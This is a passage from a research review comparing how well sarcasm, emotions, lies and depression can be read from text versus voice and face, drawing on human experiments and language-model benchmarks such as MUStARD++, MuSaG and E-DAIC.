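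To compare e-mail with voice, the researchers then gave 30 pairs of students a list of 20 statements about things like campus food and the weather. One student in each pair conveyed the statements, sarcastically or seriously, and the other judged the tone. Receivers were right about 73 percent of the time when they heard the statements and 56 percent of the time when they read them. Senders had predicted about 78 percent for both, which was close for voice but about 22 points too high for e-mail. The receivers were also unaware that they had misread the messages, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon.

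If receivers mistook sarcasm for sincerity as often as the reverse, they got about 0.16 bits of information per statement from voice and about 0.01 from e-mail. These figures are close to the 0.22 and 0.02 bits that Yadavalli and colleagues estimated for sitcom clips.

The gap between 84 and 56 percent most likely arose because the first group of senders wrote their own statements. Someone who can choose the words can signal sarcasm about campus food by exaggerating, as in "I dream about the Tuesday meatloaf", but someone who has to send "The food here is good" can signal it only through tone, which e-mail doesn't carry. The people in Walther and colleagues' chat experiment also chose their own words, and they conveyed liking as well by typing as others did face to face. But the two e-mail experiments used different students and different statements, so the 28-point gap doesn't isolate the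 effect of choosing one's own words.

Unlike most readers, the receivers in both experiments also had no earlier exchange to refer to and couldn't write back to ask what the sender meant. The 56 percent figure is therefore probably close to the worst case for typed text.

### Why they expect too much

The explanation in Kruger's *Research Highlights* is that people judge a message from their own point of view and can't easily step outside it. A sender "hears" the sarcasm while typing, so the words seem sarcastic, and the sender underestimates how much of that impression came from the imagined voice.

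To test whether general overconfidence explained why senders expect too much, Kruger's team varied what senders heard or saw and kept the messages the same. In one experiment, senders read their statements aloud before e-mailing them, either in the tone they intended or in the opposite one. Those who used the opposite tone overestimated their partners' ability to recognize the intended tone by less. In another experiment, people who watched a video of someone performing a joke before e-mailing it were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipients would find it, as the British Psychological Society recounts. General overconfidence would not depend on whether the sender had seen the video.

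This limits how far people can make up for the missing voice, because writers add cues when they think their words are unclear, and they rarely think so.

Knowing the reader well doesn't seem to solve the problem. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate. In *Overconfidence at the Keyboard* (2017), Riordan and Trichtinger tested this on the emotional tone of e-mails, in three experiments with 50, 50 and 70 participants. Writers were more confident in their friends than in strangers, but the friends read the e-mails no more accurately. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, readers were also poor judges of their own accuracy and saw more emotion in the e-mails than the writers intended. These results support the overconfidence that Kruger's team found, but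 they concern emotional tone in general, so they can't confirm the 56 percent for sarcasm.

### What writers use instead of a voice

Writers who notice the problem can signal sarcasm with punctuation, exaggeration or words that don't fit together, which *MuSaG* lists as the usual signs of sarcasm in text. Similarly, Sun and colleagues cite evidence that speakers mark sarcasm less with their voice when the words already make it obvious.

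When Thompson and Filik (2016) asked people to make their intentions clear in text messages, the participants used emoticons more often in sarcastic messages than in literal ones. In a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, the researchers suggest that an emoticon can convey sarcastic intent more quickly than extra words.

Holtgraves and Robinson studied indirect replies, which resemble sarcasm in that the reader has to look past the literal meaning. In one of their scenarios, Nick asks Paul for an opinion of Nick's presentation, and Paul answers, "It's hard to give a good presentation." The participants, 125 students over two experiments, judged whether "I didn't like your presentation" was a reasonable reading. They accepted such readings 88 percent of the time when the reply was only text, 91 percent when it came with an emoji, usually a grimace,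 and 92 percent when it was only an emoji.

The three-point gain is small, though readers could have gained only 12 points at most. Emoji helped most with opinions, where acceptance rose from 82 to 87 percent in one experiment and from 85 to 91 percent in the other. They made no reliable difference when the reply was a refusal of a request. Holtgraves and Robinson think this is because an excuse is such a conventional way to refuse that readers understand it without emoji.

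The negative reading was always the correct one in this experiment, so the results can't show whether a grimace also makes people see bad news where there is none. It may, because Filik and colleagues, whose work Holtgraves and Robinson review, found that readers were more likely to take a sincere message as sarcastic when it contained an emoticon. A wink helped readers recognise sarcasm in ambiguous messages, but neither emoticons nor punctuation made any difference when the context already made the sarcasm clear. In another study from the same review, people shown an identical emoji disagreed a quarter of the time about whether it was positive, neutral or negative.

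Without any such cue, readers tend to take a message at face value, so they usually miss sarcasm that the writer forgot to mark. *Emojis and the interpretation of text messages between friends and between acquaintances* (2021) used screenshots of short phone conversations that ended in an ambiguous message. Participants preferred the literal reading when there was no emoji, whether the two people texting were friends or acquaintances.

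### Which extra cue helps a model most

Language models face the same problem, and researchers can control exactly what a model receives. Many tests use MUStARD, the 690 sitcom clips from Castro and colleagues, or its successor, MUStARD++. According to *MuVaC* (2026), MUStARD++ has 1,202 clips, half of them sarcastic.

Li and colleagues tried several combinations of transcript, sound and video on MUStARD++. They gave them to Qwen2.5-Omni without training it for the task, and also trained classifiers on features that other large models extracted from the clips. Leaving out one input at a time shows how much each contributes beyond the other two (F1 scores):

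| Input | Untrained model | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, sound and video | 62.2 | 73.3 |
| No video | 61.8 | 70.3 |
| No transcript | 60.8 | 71.2 |
| No sound | 57.7 | 64.6 |

Removing the sound reduces performance the most in both columns. Removing the transcript reduces it only a little, partly because the audio still contains the words. The test set is small, and none of the changes for the untrained model was statistically significant overall.

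The face probably conveys more than the table suggests. Li and colleagues gave the models still frames, which don't preserve the movement in an expression, glance or gesture, so an eye roll, for example, is hard to recognise.

Earlier dialogue helped much less than sound on the English clips. In Sun and colleagues' test, adding it barely improved Qwen3-Omni's ranking of the clips and made the model's yes-or-no answers worse, with F1 falling from 69.0 to 65.8. Flattening the recordings' pitch and loudness, while keeping the words and timing, lowered the ranking score by 10.6 points. The small benefit from dialogue is odd because *Beyond Isolated Utterances* (2026) describes the sarcasm in these clips as often depending on the dialogue before them. The model may have used the dialogue poorly.

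Dialogue did help on the Mandarin conversations, and delivery may matter even less there than it first appeared. Flattening the voice lowered scores by 4.6 points over the whole collection, but by only 0.6 when Sun and colleagues compared clips from the same conversation. In English, the drop stayed at 9.0 points even when they compared clips of the same speaker.

Adding sound also helped most on German television clips. In *MuSaG*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 81.7 with the transcript alone, 83.6 with video added, and 86.9 with sound added. Adding both gave 83.4, so video seems to have hurt the model's performance when it also had sound.

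In that test, adding up to 15 seconds of context lowered the best text model's score from 83.3 to 45.6, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the models lost track of which sentence to judge. If so, the drop reflects a weakness of those models that human readers don't usually share, and it is weak evidence about how informative context is.

*MuSaG* also reports scores for people on the 155 statements whose sarcasm all three judges of the full video agreed on. People scored 87.9 when they only heard the clips, 86.1 when they only read the transcripts, and 68.6 when they only saw the silent video. Hearing the voice instead of reading the transcript raised the score by less than 2 points, compared with 17 percentage points in Kruger's experiment with ready-made statements. The German clips come from satirical shows, and the statements average 23 words, which gave speakers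 plenty of room to put the sarcasm into words. Using only statements that all the judges agreed on also removed the hardest cases. The two results are still compatible, because a transcript can preserve sarcasm well when the speaker built it into the sentence, but hardly at all when the speaker relied on tone.

### "Great, that's exactly what I needed"

Suppose a user types this to a chatbot. The words fit gratitude and sarcasm equally well, so a developer who counts the message as praise in training could be rewarding a bad answer.

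Most people who type it probably mean it. If 5 percent are being sarcastic, the odds of sarcasm are 1 to 19. Each further cue multiplies these odds by how much more common the cue is with sarcastic messages than with sincere ones. The figures for the chat log and the emoji below are invented, but multiplying the odds is the standard way to combine evidence when the cues don't depend on each other.

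The chat log shows what the user was replying to, which might be a four-page response to a request for a three-line summary. If a failure that obvious comes before 60 percent of sarcastic messages and 2 percent of sincere ones, it multiplies the odds of sarcasm by 30, from 1:19 to 30:19, which is a 61 percent chance.

If 20 percent of sarcastic users add an eye-roll emoji and only 0.5 percent of sincere users do, seeing one multiplies the odds of sarcasm by another 40 and raises the chance from 61 to 98 percent. Without an emoji, the chance only drops to 56 percent, because most sarcastic users don't add one either.

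If the user had spoken the message, their voice would have helped, but perhaps less than one might expect. Receivers in Kruger's experiment were right 73 percent of the time by voice. If they were equally accurate on sarcastic and sincere lines, a sarcastic tone multiplied the odds that a line was sarcastic by 2.7. Hearing that tone would raise the chance that the user's message was sarcastic from 5 percent to about 12 percent without the chat log, and from 61 percent to 81 percent with it.

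A model might also misinterpret tone of voice. The sarcastic lines in MUStARD++ tend to be lower in pitch than the sincere ones, but Chen and colleagues found that models associate sarcasm with a high pitch and irregular pauses. They took sincere English lines that two Qwen models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8 percent and lengthened the pauses by about half. The Qwen models then classified between 34 and 61 percent of the lines as sarcastic, depending on the model and the input, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for at most 17 percent. A model could therefore mistake a delighted user's high-pitched "Great!", followed by a pause, for sarcasm, even if it would have understood the typed message.

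The user's next message may be the best evidence of whether a remark was sarcastic. A follow-up such as "Now can you do it in three lines, like I asked?" leaves little doubt, and it is in the chat log even without a voice recording.

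## How well can feelings be read from words, voice and face?

Feelings are harder to check than sarcasm. A speaker usually knows whether their remark was sarcastic, but someone can be bored, hurt and slightly amused at the same moment and struggle to name any of it. Psychologists who test how well people read each other's feelings still nearly always compare the guesses with the other person's own account of what they felt. They call the closeness of the match empathic accuracy.

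By this measure, observers usually lose little when they can't see a speaker's face and a great deal when they can't make out the words. The loss from reading a transcript generally falls in between. Readers can still tell much of what a speaker thought and felt, but they tend to do worse than people who hear the same words.

### Marking guesses about feelings

The psychologist William Ickes and colleagues introduced the usual method in 1990. Researchers film a conversation and play it back to one of the people in it. That person stops the recording wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Observers then watch the same recording, paused at the same places, and write what they think the person was thinking or feeling. Trained coders score how closely the two answers match.

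In an example from *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007), a student had written "BORED!" An observer who wrote that the student was uninterested, bored and uncomfortable got the full 2 points. One who wrote "calm, just listening; no emotion" got 1 point, and one who thought the student was probably interested got 0.

Another version uses a slider instead of written answers. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, filmed people telling emotional stories from their own lives. Each narrator then watched the film and moved a slider between "very negative" and "very positive" to show how they had felt while speaking. Observers used the same method to rate how they thought the narrator felt. The score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

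Both versions depend on self-report, which may bias the results towards words. Speakers hear themselves again when they watch the tape, so they may partly infer what they felt from what they said. An observer who also relies on the words would then score well partly because both used the same cue. Hall and Schmid Mast told their speakers to report only what they distinctly remembered, and they think this bias is unlikely but can't rule it out. Zaki and colleagues note that observers who must write down what a speaker felt may also find the speaker's words the most useful cue, a problem their slider avoids.

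The slider has a different weakness, because it is scored by correlation, which measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together and ignores how high or low they are. An observer who rates a desperate narrator as mildly glum throughout can still get a perfect score, as long as the ratings rise and fall at the right moments. The slider also can't distinguish grief from rage, since both are negative.

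Some people also have trouble saying what they feel. Flykt, Hörlin and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Emotion Recognition and the Understanding of Others’ Unspoken Thoughts and Feelings*, gave participants a list of emotion words because people in earlier trials had been unsure which word to use for their own feelings. Others know what they feel but would rather not say. If a speaker is ashamed of being upset and leaves it out of the report, the coders will mark an observer wrong for noticing it. Empathic accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure of how well people understand feelings the other person is willing to admit, but a poor one for feelings the person wants to hide.

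### Taking away the picture, the voice or the words

Gesn and Ickes (1999) showed observers three-minute films of women talking about real problems in a simulated therapy session. Some observers had picture and sound, others had only the sound, and the two groups were about equally accurate. A third group saw the picture but heard a soundtrack filtered until the words were unintelligible. According to Flykt and colleagues, this group was about a third as accurate as people who could understand the speech.

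The experiment showed that words matter a great deal, but it didn't test words alone. Hall and Schmid Mast point out that filtering distorts the sound and is frustrating to listen to, so it may also have made the voice seem less useful than it is. They therefore ran a version with four presentations: the full video, the sound alone, a written transcript, and the video with the sound off.

Their recordings came from pairs of students who spent eight minutes arguing about the most influential films of the past ten years. Whoever got more of their own choices onto the final list won two dollars. The researchers cut 16 excerpts, averaging about 28 seconds. Half ended when the student had reported a thought, such as "Stop going so fast", and half when the student had reported a feeling, such as "beaten". The judges were 197 other students. Some inferred both thoughts and feelings, as is usual,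 and others inferred only thoughts or only feelings.

The task was hard, and judges averaged 6.87 out of a possible 32 points across all conditions. In the table, the total column is for judges given the usual instructions. The other two columns are for judges who looked only for thoughts or only for feelings, and each counts only the eight excerpts of that kind.

| | Thoughts and feelings (out of 32) | Thoughts only (out of 16) | Feelings only (out of 16) |
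|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 9.06 | 3.02 | 5.20 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 3.59 | 4.56 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| Silent video | 4.15 | 2.59 | 2.94 |

Judges scored some of these points by luck. When Hall and Schmid Mast shuffled the answers of 17 judges, so that coders marked each answer against the wrong excerpt, the average score was still 1.89. Subtracting that from the first column leaves 7.17 points for the full video, 6.97 for sound, 4.23 for the transcript and 2.26 for silent video. By this rough calculation, the transcript preserved about 59 percent of what judges could get from the full video, and sound alone preserved 97 percent.

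Hall and Schmid Mast conclude that words contributed most, then the voice, then what the judges could see. The evidence that visual cues contributed least is strong, since adding the picture to the sound gained only 0.20 points. The evidence that words contributed most is weaker. Judges did much better with the three versions that included words, taken as a group, than with silent video, but the transcript's own lead over silent video was not statistically significant. Adding the voice to the words gained 2.74 points, so judges missed a good deal when they had only the text. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, suggest that reading may also be a harder task than listening. If so, part of the gap reflects the effort of reading, and the text contains more than the judges got out of it.

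The last two columns seem to show that text conveys thoughts well and feelings badly. That would matter for AI, because a thought like "Stop going so fast" is the kind of thing a chatbot's developer wants to know about a user's preferences, while a feeling like "beaten" is closer to distress. Judges who looked only for thoughts did about as well with the transcript as with any other version. Those who looked for feelings scored about two thirds as high with the transcript as with the full video. But the pattern didn't hold under the usual instructions, where transcript readers scored 2.74 on thoughts and listeners scored 4.90. Each figure comes from only 11 to 24 judges, so some of the differences between columns are probably due to chance.

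Judges may also attend to different cues depending on whether they are looking for thoughts or feelings. In an informal survey of 19 people by Hall and Schmid Mast, most said that words express thoughts more than feelings, and about half said that nonverbal cues express feelings more than thoughts. The judges seem to have acted on similar beliefs. Among those who looked only for thoughts, the excerpts that were easy with full video were no easier than the others without sound. Among those who looked for feelings, how easy an excerpt was with full video correlated moderately with how easy it was without sound, as one would expect if they were paying more attention to the face.

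### How much the picture adds

In the slider experiments, observers also read feelings more accurately from sound alone than from silent video, although they never had to put a feeling into words. In Zaki and colleagues' study, 93 observers rated stories told by 11 people. Their ratings had an average correlation with the narrators' own of 0.47 when they could see and hear the narrator, 0.31 when they could only hear, and 0.21 when they could only see. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the narrators' ratings that the observers' ratings account for, which is roughly 22, 10 and 4 percent.

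The picture seems to add much more here than it did in Hall and Schmid Mast's study. But Zaki and colleagues took the results for picture and sound together from an earlier study, and the observers in that earlier study may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the picture.

Later experiments found no such benefit. In *Mu rhythm suppression over sensorimotor regions is associated with greater empathic accuracy* (Genzer, Ong and colleagues, 2022), 20 students in California each rated some stories with only sound, some with only video and some with both. The researchers repeated this with 46 students in Jerusalem, using stories in Hebrew. Both times, people were about as accurate with sound alone as with sound and video, and clearly less accurate with video alone. They had already gone through each clip once while the researchers recorded their brain activity, so these results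 are for a second hearing. *Differential impacts of audiovisual information on empathic accuracy in people with schizophrenia* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant difference between sound alone and sound with video for 50 healthy adults in China, though each person rated only one positive and one negative story in each form.

Seeing a speaker's face can change how people judge the speaker's feelings without making those judgments more accurate. Wang and colleagues also tested 119 young adults, half of whom took little pleasure in social contact. When participants could see someone telling a happy story, they rated the narrator's feelings as more positive than when they only listened (7.79 against 7.39 on a nine-point scale). Wang and colleagues report no matching gain in how closely the ratings followed the narrator's own.

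None of these slider experiments included a transcript, so they can't separate the effect of the words from that of the tone. Zaki and colleagues suspect that accuracy came mostly from the words, but they note that words and tone may have conveyed the same feelings, in which case either would have been enough. They found that happy stories with more emotional language were easier to follow by ear, although such language made up only 2.29 percent of what people said.

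### Listening without looking

Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, argued that people read feelings better when they only hear the speaker than when they can also see them. Kraus reasoned that people deliberately express much of what they feel through the voice, so a listener who isn't distracted by a face attends to the best source. In one of five experiments testing this, strangers talked with the lights on and then in the dark. In another, they discussed workplace scenarios by voice alone or with video.

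Observers rated how strongly the speaker felt each of several emotions, and the speakers rated themselves. Kraus measured the average distance between the two sets of ratings, so a lower number is better. The fifth experiment had four groups:

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Voice only | 2.41 |
| Voice with video | 2.54 |
| Silent video | 2.73 |
| Transcript read by a monotone machine voice | 2.97 |

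The advantage of voice alone over voice with video is 0.13 points, or about 5 percent of the error. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), a reanalysis of all five experiments, calls the advantage "so slight as to not be of any practical importance". *American Psychologist*, which published Kraus's original article, also published the criticism and a reply.

Kraus's supplementary analyses also suggest caution, because the advantage depends partly on how the answers are scored. Suppose a speaker rates their amusement as 6, embarrassment as 4 and anger as 1. One observer guesses 4, 2 and 0, and another guesses 4, 5 and 3. Both are off by 1.67 points on average. But the first has the emotions in the right order and only underestimates their strength, while the second thinks the speaker was more embarrassed than amused. If we instead correlate each observer's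 ratings with the speaker's, the first scores 0.99 and the second 0.60.

When Kraus used correlations of this kind, people did significantly better with voice alone than with voice and video in only two of the five experiments. In the other three, the averages were still higher for voice alone. Part of the original advantage may therefore be that listeners were better at judging how strong feelings were, but not much better at telling which feelings they were.

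At least the advantage didn't come from speakers trying harder when nobody could see them. Coders who watched the conversations, with a night-vision camera in the dark room, rated people as slightly less expressive in the dark than in the light.

The dispute is about whether removing the picture helps. Neither side's results suggest that removing it does much harm, which fits Genzer and colleagues' experiments. For someone supervising a voice assistant, adding a camera would probably do little to make ordinary judgements about feelings more accurate. The 0.56-point gap between the human voice and the machine reading is more than four times the disputed gap, and it seems to count against relying on text.

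### The trouble with a monotone

People with only the words did at least as well as people with silent video in Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, but worse in Kraus's. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

The clips in Kraus's fifth experiment showed people teasing each other. Teasing uses insults that both people are supposed to enjoy, but often only the smile or the tone makes that clear, so a transcript of it can read like a quarrel. Hall and Schmid Mast's students, by contrast, were arguing for their favourite films, and someone who is trying to persuade has good reason to say plainly what they mean.

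A machine voice also differs from a page of text. Readers can imagine a voice that suits the words, while listeners hear a flat tone that doesn't, which may make an insult sound cold or a joke sound bored. Listeners also have to keep up with the machine, while Hall and Schmid Mast's readers went at their own pace. The 2.97 therefore probably overstates how much feeling a written transcript would have lost.

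The scoring also matters, because Hall and Schmid Mast's coders gave points only if a judge came up with something like "Stop going so fast", which is nearly impossible from a silent picture. Kraus's observers instead rated a list of emotions. Someone who sees two people laughing can guess that amusement should be high and anger low, and do fairly well without knowing what the joke was.

These explanations are plausible but untested, because neither experiment varied one of these factors while holding the others constant. If they are right, a transcript works worst when people's words don't match their feelings and the observer only needs a general impression of the mood, and best when people say what they mean and the observer needs to know exactly what that was.

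### What language models get from a transcript

People may also miss feelings that a transcript does convey. Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, compared people with language models from the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families. The models received transcripts of videos in which people told complex emotional stories from their own lives. The 127 human participants, all students, either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, which also gave them the speakers' faces and voices.

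The models were at least as accurate as the students, for positive and negative emotions separately. Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone can support accurate judgements of emotion, but that people may not make full use of them.

If a model can get as much from the text of a story as a person gets from the whole video, then readers in experiments like Hall and Schmid Mast's did worse than listeners at least partly because they missed information that was in the text. A developer who has a capable model review long, open conversations may understand the users' feelings at least as well as an ordinary person who watched them talk. Laboratories have released much stronger models since GPT-4.

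Text probably works so well here partly because a story describes a situation, and situations predict feelings. Zaki and colleagues give the example of a friend who tells you, with a neutral face and voice, that she has failed an important exam. You can infer that she feels bad because most people would. Hodges and Kezer describe an earlier study in which observers guessed the thoughts of new mothers. Observers who relied more on stereotypes, such as that new mothers are short of sleep and love their babies, were more accurate because the women did have such thoughts. Language models have learned from a huge number of accounts of exams, births and funerals, so they should be good at this kind of inference.

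Inferring feelings from a person's situation works less well for people who react in unusual ways. If someone feels mostly relief after a parent's death and doesn't mention it, a model relying on the situation will predict grief. A model can regularly misread such people and still have a high average score over many stories.

The storytellers had also agreed to describe an emotional event, and presumably wanted their listeners to follow it. In Genzer and colleagues' similar experiments, the stories lasted about two to four minutes. A chatbot user who types "ok thanks" provides no story or situation, and someone who chooses their words to avoid worrying anyone may provide a misleading one. Oded and colleagues' experiment doesn't test either case, though one would expect the voice to matter most in such cases. For example, a classifier could tell almost nothing about emotion from the words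 in the single sentences that Yadavalli and colleagues studied.

The result also doesn't show that the voice is redundant in long stories. The models had no access to it, so we don't know how much better they would have done with it. Human observers use both words and voice imperfectly, so a model can outperform them using words alone and still miss information in the voice.

### How reliable is a facial expression?

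Silent video may do so badly because faces don't show feelings clearly. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether faces do. They say an expression must be both reliable and specific before anyone can infer an emotion from it. Reliability is how often people make the expression when they feel the emotion, such as how often angry people scowl. Specificity is how far the expression is limited to that emotion. A scowl is specific to anger if people rarely scowl when they are not angry.

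Scowling is a poor guide to whether someone is angry. Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30 percent of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating, are confused or have a stomach ache.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone is angry 10 percent of the time and scowls in 30 percent of angry moments and 5 percent of other moments. In 1,000 moments, they would scowl 30 times when angry and 45 times when not, so the chance that a scowl means anger is 30 out of 75, or 40 percent. That is four times the starting figure, but because of the scowl's low specificity, an observer who took every scowl for anger would still be wrong more often than right. Its low reliability means that a calm face is little reassurance, since the absence of a scowl lowers the chance of anger only from 10 percent to about 8.

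*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined many studies to measure how often happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise came with the facial expressions that theories of emotion predict. On a scale where 1 would mean always, the average was 0.13 for the complete expression and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was about 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

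Faces are even harder to read in conversation, because people also use their expressions to manage how they come across. Flykt and colleagues cite a study in which both speakers and listeners smiled consistently while the speakers told stories about being angry. Therapy clients may smile or laugh when they describe painful events. In another study, people smiled more at strongly disgusting pictures than at mildly disgusting ones. A supervisor who took smiles as a sign that a user was content would misread such cases.

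Zaki and colleagues found a similar bias in their storytellers. Coders who watched without sound rated the storytellers' expressions as more intense in happy stories than in unhappy ones, 2.75 against 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 6. But the storytellers used more emotional words in the unhappy stories. Text may therefore lose less information about bad feelings than about good ones, at least when people are willing to talk about them.

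The exception was people who had described themselves as emotionally expressive in a questionnaire. During unhappy stories, their faces showed more emotion than other narrators' did, and observers who watched silent video followed their feelings better. During happy stories, their faces showed about as much as everyone else's, but they used more emotional language, which helped observers who heard only the audio. How much is lost without video therefore depends on the speaker as well as the feeling.

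One test described by Flykt and colleagues uses short clips of actors expressing twelve emotions while speaking nonsense sentences. On a set of 24 clips, 260 people scored an average of 12.9 with only the picture, 10.2 with only the voice and 15.1 with both. People did better with the face than the voice here, but in the experiments with real stories they did better with sound than with the picture. Nonsense sentences lack the meaningful words that make ordinary speech useful. Actors also choose expressions that others will recognise, which may partly explain the common belief that faces are easy to read.

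Skill at such tests may not carry over to real conversations. Flykt and colleagues gave this test and a simpler one to 60 students in psychology, nursing and social work, who also listened to a fellow student describe an emotional event from their life. Higher scores did not predict a better understanding of what the speaker had thought and felt.

### Lies by eye and by ear

Lies are a good test of whether speakers' bodies give them away when they control their words, because researchers know which statements are false and don't have to rely on anyone's account of their feelings. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 reports with more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges were right about 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies.

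If half the statements are lies, such judgements provide less than 0.01 bits of information per statement. That is about as little as Kruger's e-mail readers learned about sarcasm from ready-made statements.

Contrary to the popular view, judges were slightly more accurate about lies they could hear than about lies they could only see. With silent video they did little better than guessing, and with spoken or written words they did slightly better. A person who reads a transcript therefore loses very little ability to detect lies, mainly because people have little of that ability even when they can see and hear the speaker.

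These are averages over brief encounters, mostly between strangers, in which the judges had no way to check the facts. They show that people without special training or equipment rarely find signs of a lie in the voice or face, but such signs may still exist. Most of the lies were not about distress, and whether the voice reveals hidden distress is a separate question.

### Who gets misread

Average accuracy hides differences between speakers. *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) tested the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other. In the study, 81 people from the general population watched video clips of autistic and non-autistic narrators describing events that had made them happy, sad, angry or afraid, as well as a neutral event. The observers continuously rated how strong the narrator's emotion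 was, without knowing which narrators were autistic.

The observers rated how strong the feeling was from moment to moment. For happy stories, their ratings correlated 0.87 with those of non-autistic narrators but only 0.78 with those of autistic ones. For sad stories, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.86. There was no significant difference for anger, fear or the neutral clips. The observers were about equally good at naming the emotion for both kinds of narrator, though they had only six options and the story itself may have made the answer obvious.

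All of these observers could see, hear and understand the narrator, but this did not prevent the misreading. Seeing and hearing the narrator may even have contributed to it if, as Cheang and colleagues suggest, autistic people's faces and voices express emotion in ways that others are not used to. In that case, a transcript would remove some misleading cues along with the useful ones. But the experiment did not test transcripts, and it had only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators, so the difference could be due to those particular people.

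About half of autistic people also have alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own feelings, according to Cheang and colleagues. This makes autistic people's self-reports a less certain standard, so a low score may mean that the observer, the narrator or both were wrong.

Misreading across cultures seems like another risk. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 white American students to infer the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East, using filmed interviews about the men's beliefs and opinions. Students who relied on stereotypes inferred the men's thoughts more accurately, possibly because their stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had assumed. The researchers had expected these students to do worse.

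Students also did better when their guesses stayed closer to what the man was saying at that moment. This strategy works just as well with a transcript, but it depends on people saying what they are thinking. Hodges and Kezer note that speakers often don't, even when they aren't trying to deceive. They may be holding back out of politeness, worrying about how their last remark was received, or planning dinner.

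## Do voice and face reveal distress that words hide?

Strangers usually learn more about a storyteller's feelings from the words than from the face. Distress could be an exception because people often have reasons to hide it, and a flat voice or a fixed smile might then reveal what they don't say.

In recorded interviews and crisis-line calls, models given the transcript usually recognise depression and suicide risk better than models given only the voice, and adding the voice to the transcript usually helps little. Most people in these recordings were talking fairly openly about how they felt, so the results are much weaker evidence about people who hide their distress. People also tend to admit more when they think nobody is judging them, so a typed conversation may make up for some of the information lost with the voice.

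### Upset, depression and suicidal crisis

Ordinary upset can pass within minutes, and studies usually identify it from the person's own account of how they felt at the time, whereas depression lasts for weeks. Many studies define depression by the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on which people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of eight symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 24 is a positive screen. A diagnosis also needs a clinician's judgement.

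A suicidal crisis may call for help the same day. Helpline operators often assess it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose questions range from a wish to be dead to a specific plan and the intention to carry it out. Researchers can also track who later attempts suicide.

Any comparison between channels depends on the standard used to measure distress. As with empathic accuracy, questionnaires and rating scales favour words, because someone who hides depression from an interviewer may hide it there too. A later suicide attempt is a more independent standard, but the data take months to collect, and many people at risk never make an attempt.

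### The same people in words, voice and face

Most comparisons of words, voice and face in depression use DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 recorded interviews in American English. The interviewer is Ellie, an animated figure on a screen, and a hidden operator chooses her lines from 191 ready-made prompts. An extended collection, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews and an automatic version of Ellie. Every participant filled in the PHQ-8. Researchers turn each interview into a transcript, a series of voice measurements and a series of face measurements. They train models on each of these alone and in combination, then test them on people who were not in the training data.

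Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, did this with E-DAIC, using 163 people for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. They removed the interviewer's speech and had the model predict each person's PHQ-8 total. Their main measure is the concordance correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when the predictions are consistently too high or too low.

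| Input | Agreement | Average error in PHQ-8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.746 | 3.36 |
| Voice | 0.002 | 5.38 |
| Face | 0.016 | 5.39 |
| Words and voice | 0.766 | 3.31 |
| Words and face | 0.763 | 3.31 |
| All three | 0.762 | 3.30 |

With only the voice or only the face, the model did no better than guessing roughly the average for everyone. Adding both to the words improved agreement by 0.016, less than the score varied across training runs with different random starting points.

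Tang and colleagues also found that the trained models relied almost entirely on the transcript. Replacing a person's voice with somebody else's changed none of the predictions, replacing the face changed 5 percent, and replacing the words changed more than 80 percent.

Depressed people may still sound and look different from everyone else. The voice measurements summarise each utterance as a whole, so a voice that cracks on one word would barely affect them. The combined models also started from a finished text model that the researchers kept fixed, which may have limited how much voice and face could add. Finally, the PHQ-8 covers two weeks, while a voice can only reflect how someone is during the interview.

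The transcript worked better for some symptoms than for others. In the model, low mood, a sense of failure, loss of interest and poor concentration indicated severity more sharply than sleep, appetite, tiredness and slowed or restless movement. Tang and colleagues suggest that the physical symptoms need direct questions or observation because people put them into words less often.

Other studies found that the voice helps more. In *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025), a model had an F1 score of 0.564 on DAIC-WOZ with text alone, 0.720 with audio added and 0.789 with video as well. These gains are large, but they come from a development set of only 35 interviews, and the text model was weak. On the same interviews, one of the models in Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues' *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) scored 0.81 for depressed participants and 0.85 on average, using only the participants'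 words. As with sarcasm, the voice seems to add most when the model is poor at interpreting text.

*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) also found that a combination of sources beat any single one, this time in routine patient interviews. The combination included clinical records as well as sound and text, so the improvement can't be attributed to the voice alone.

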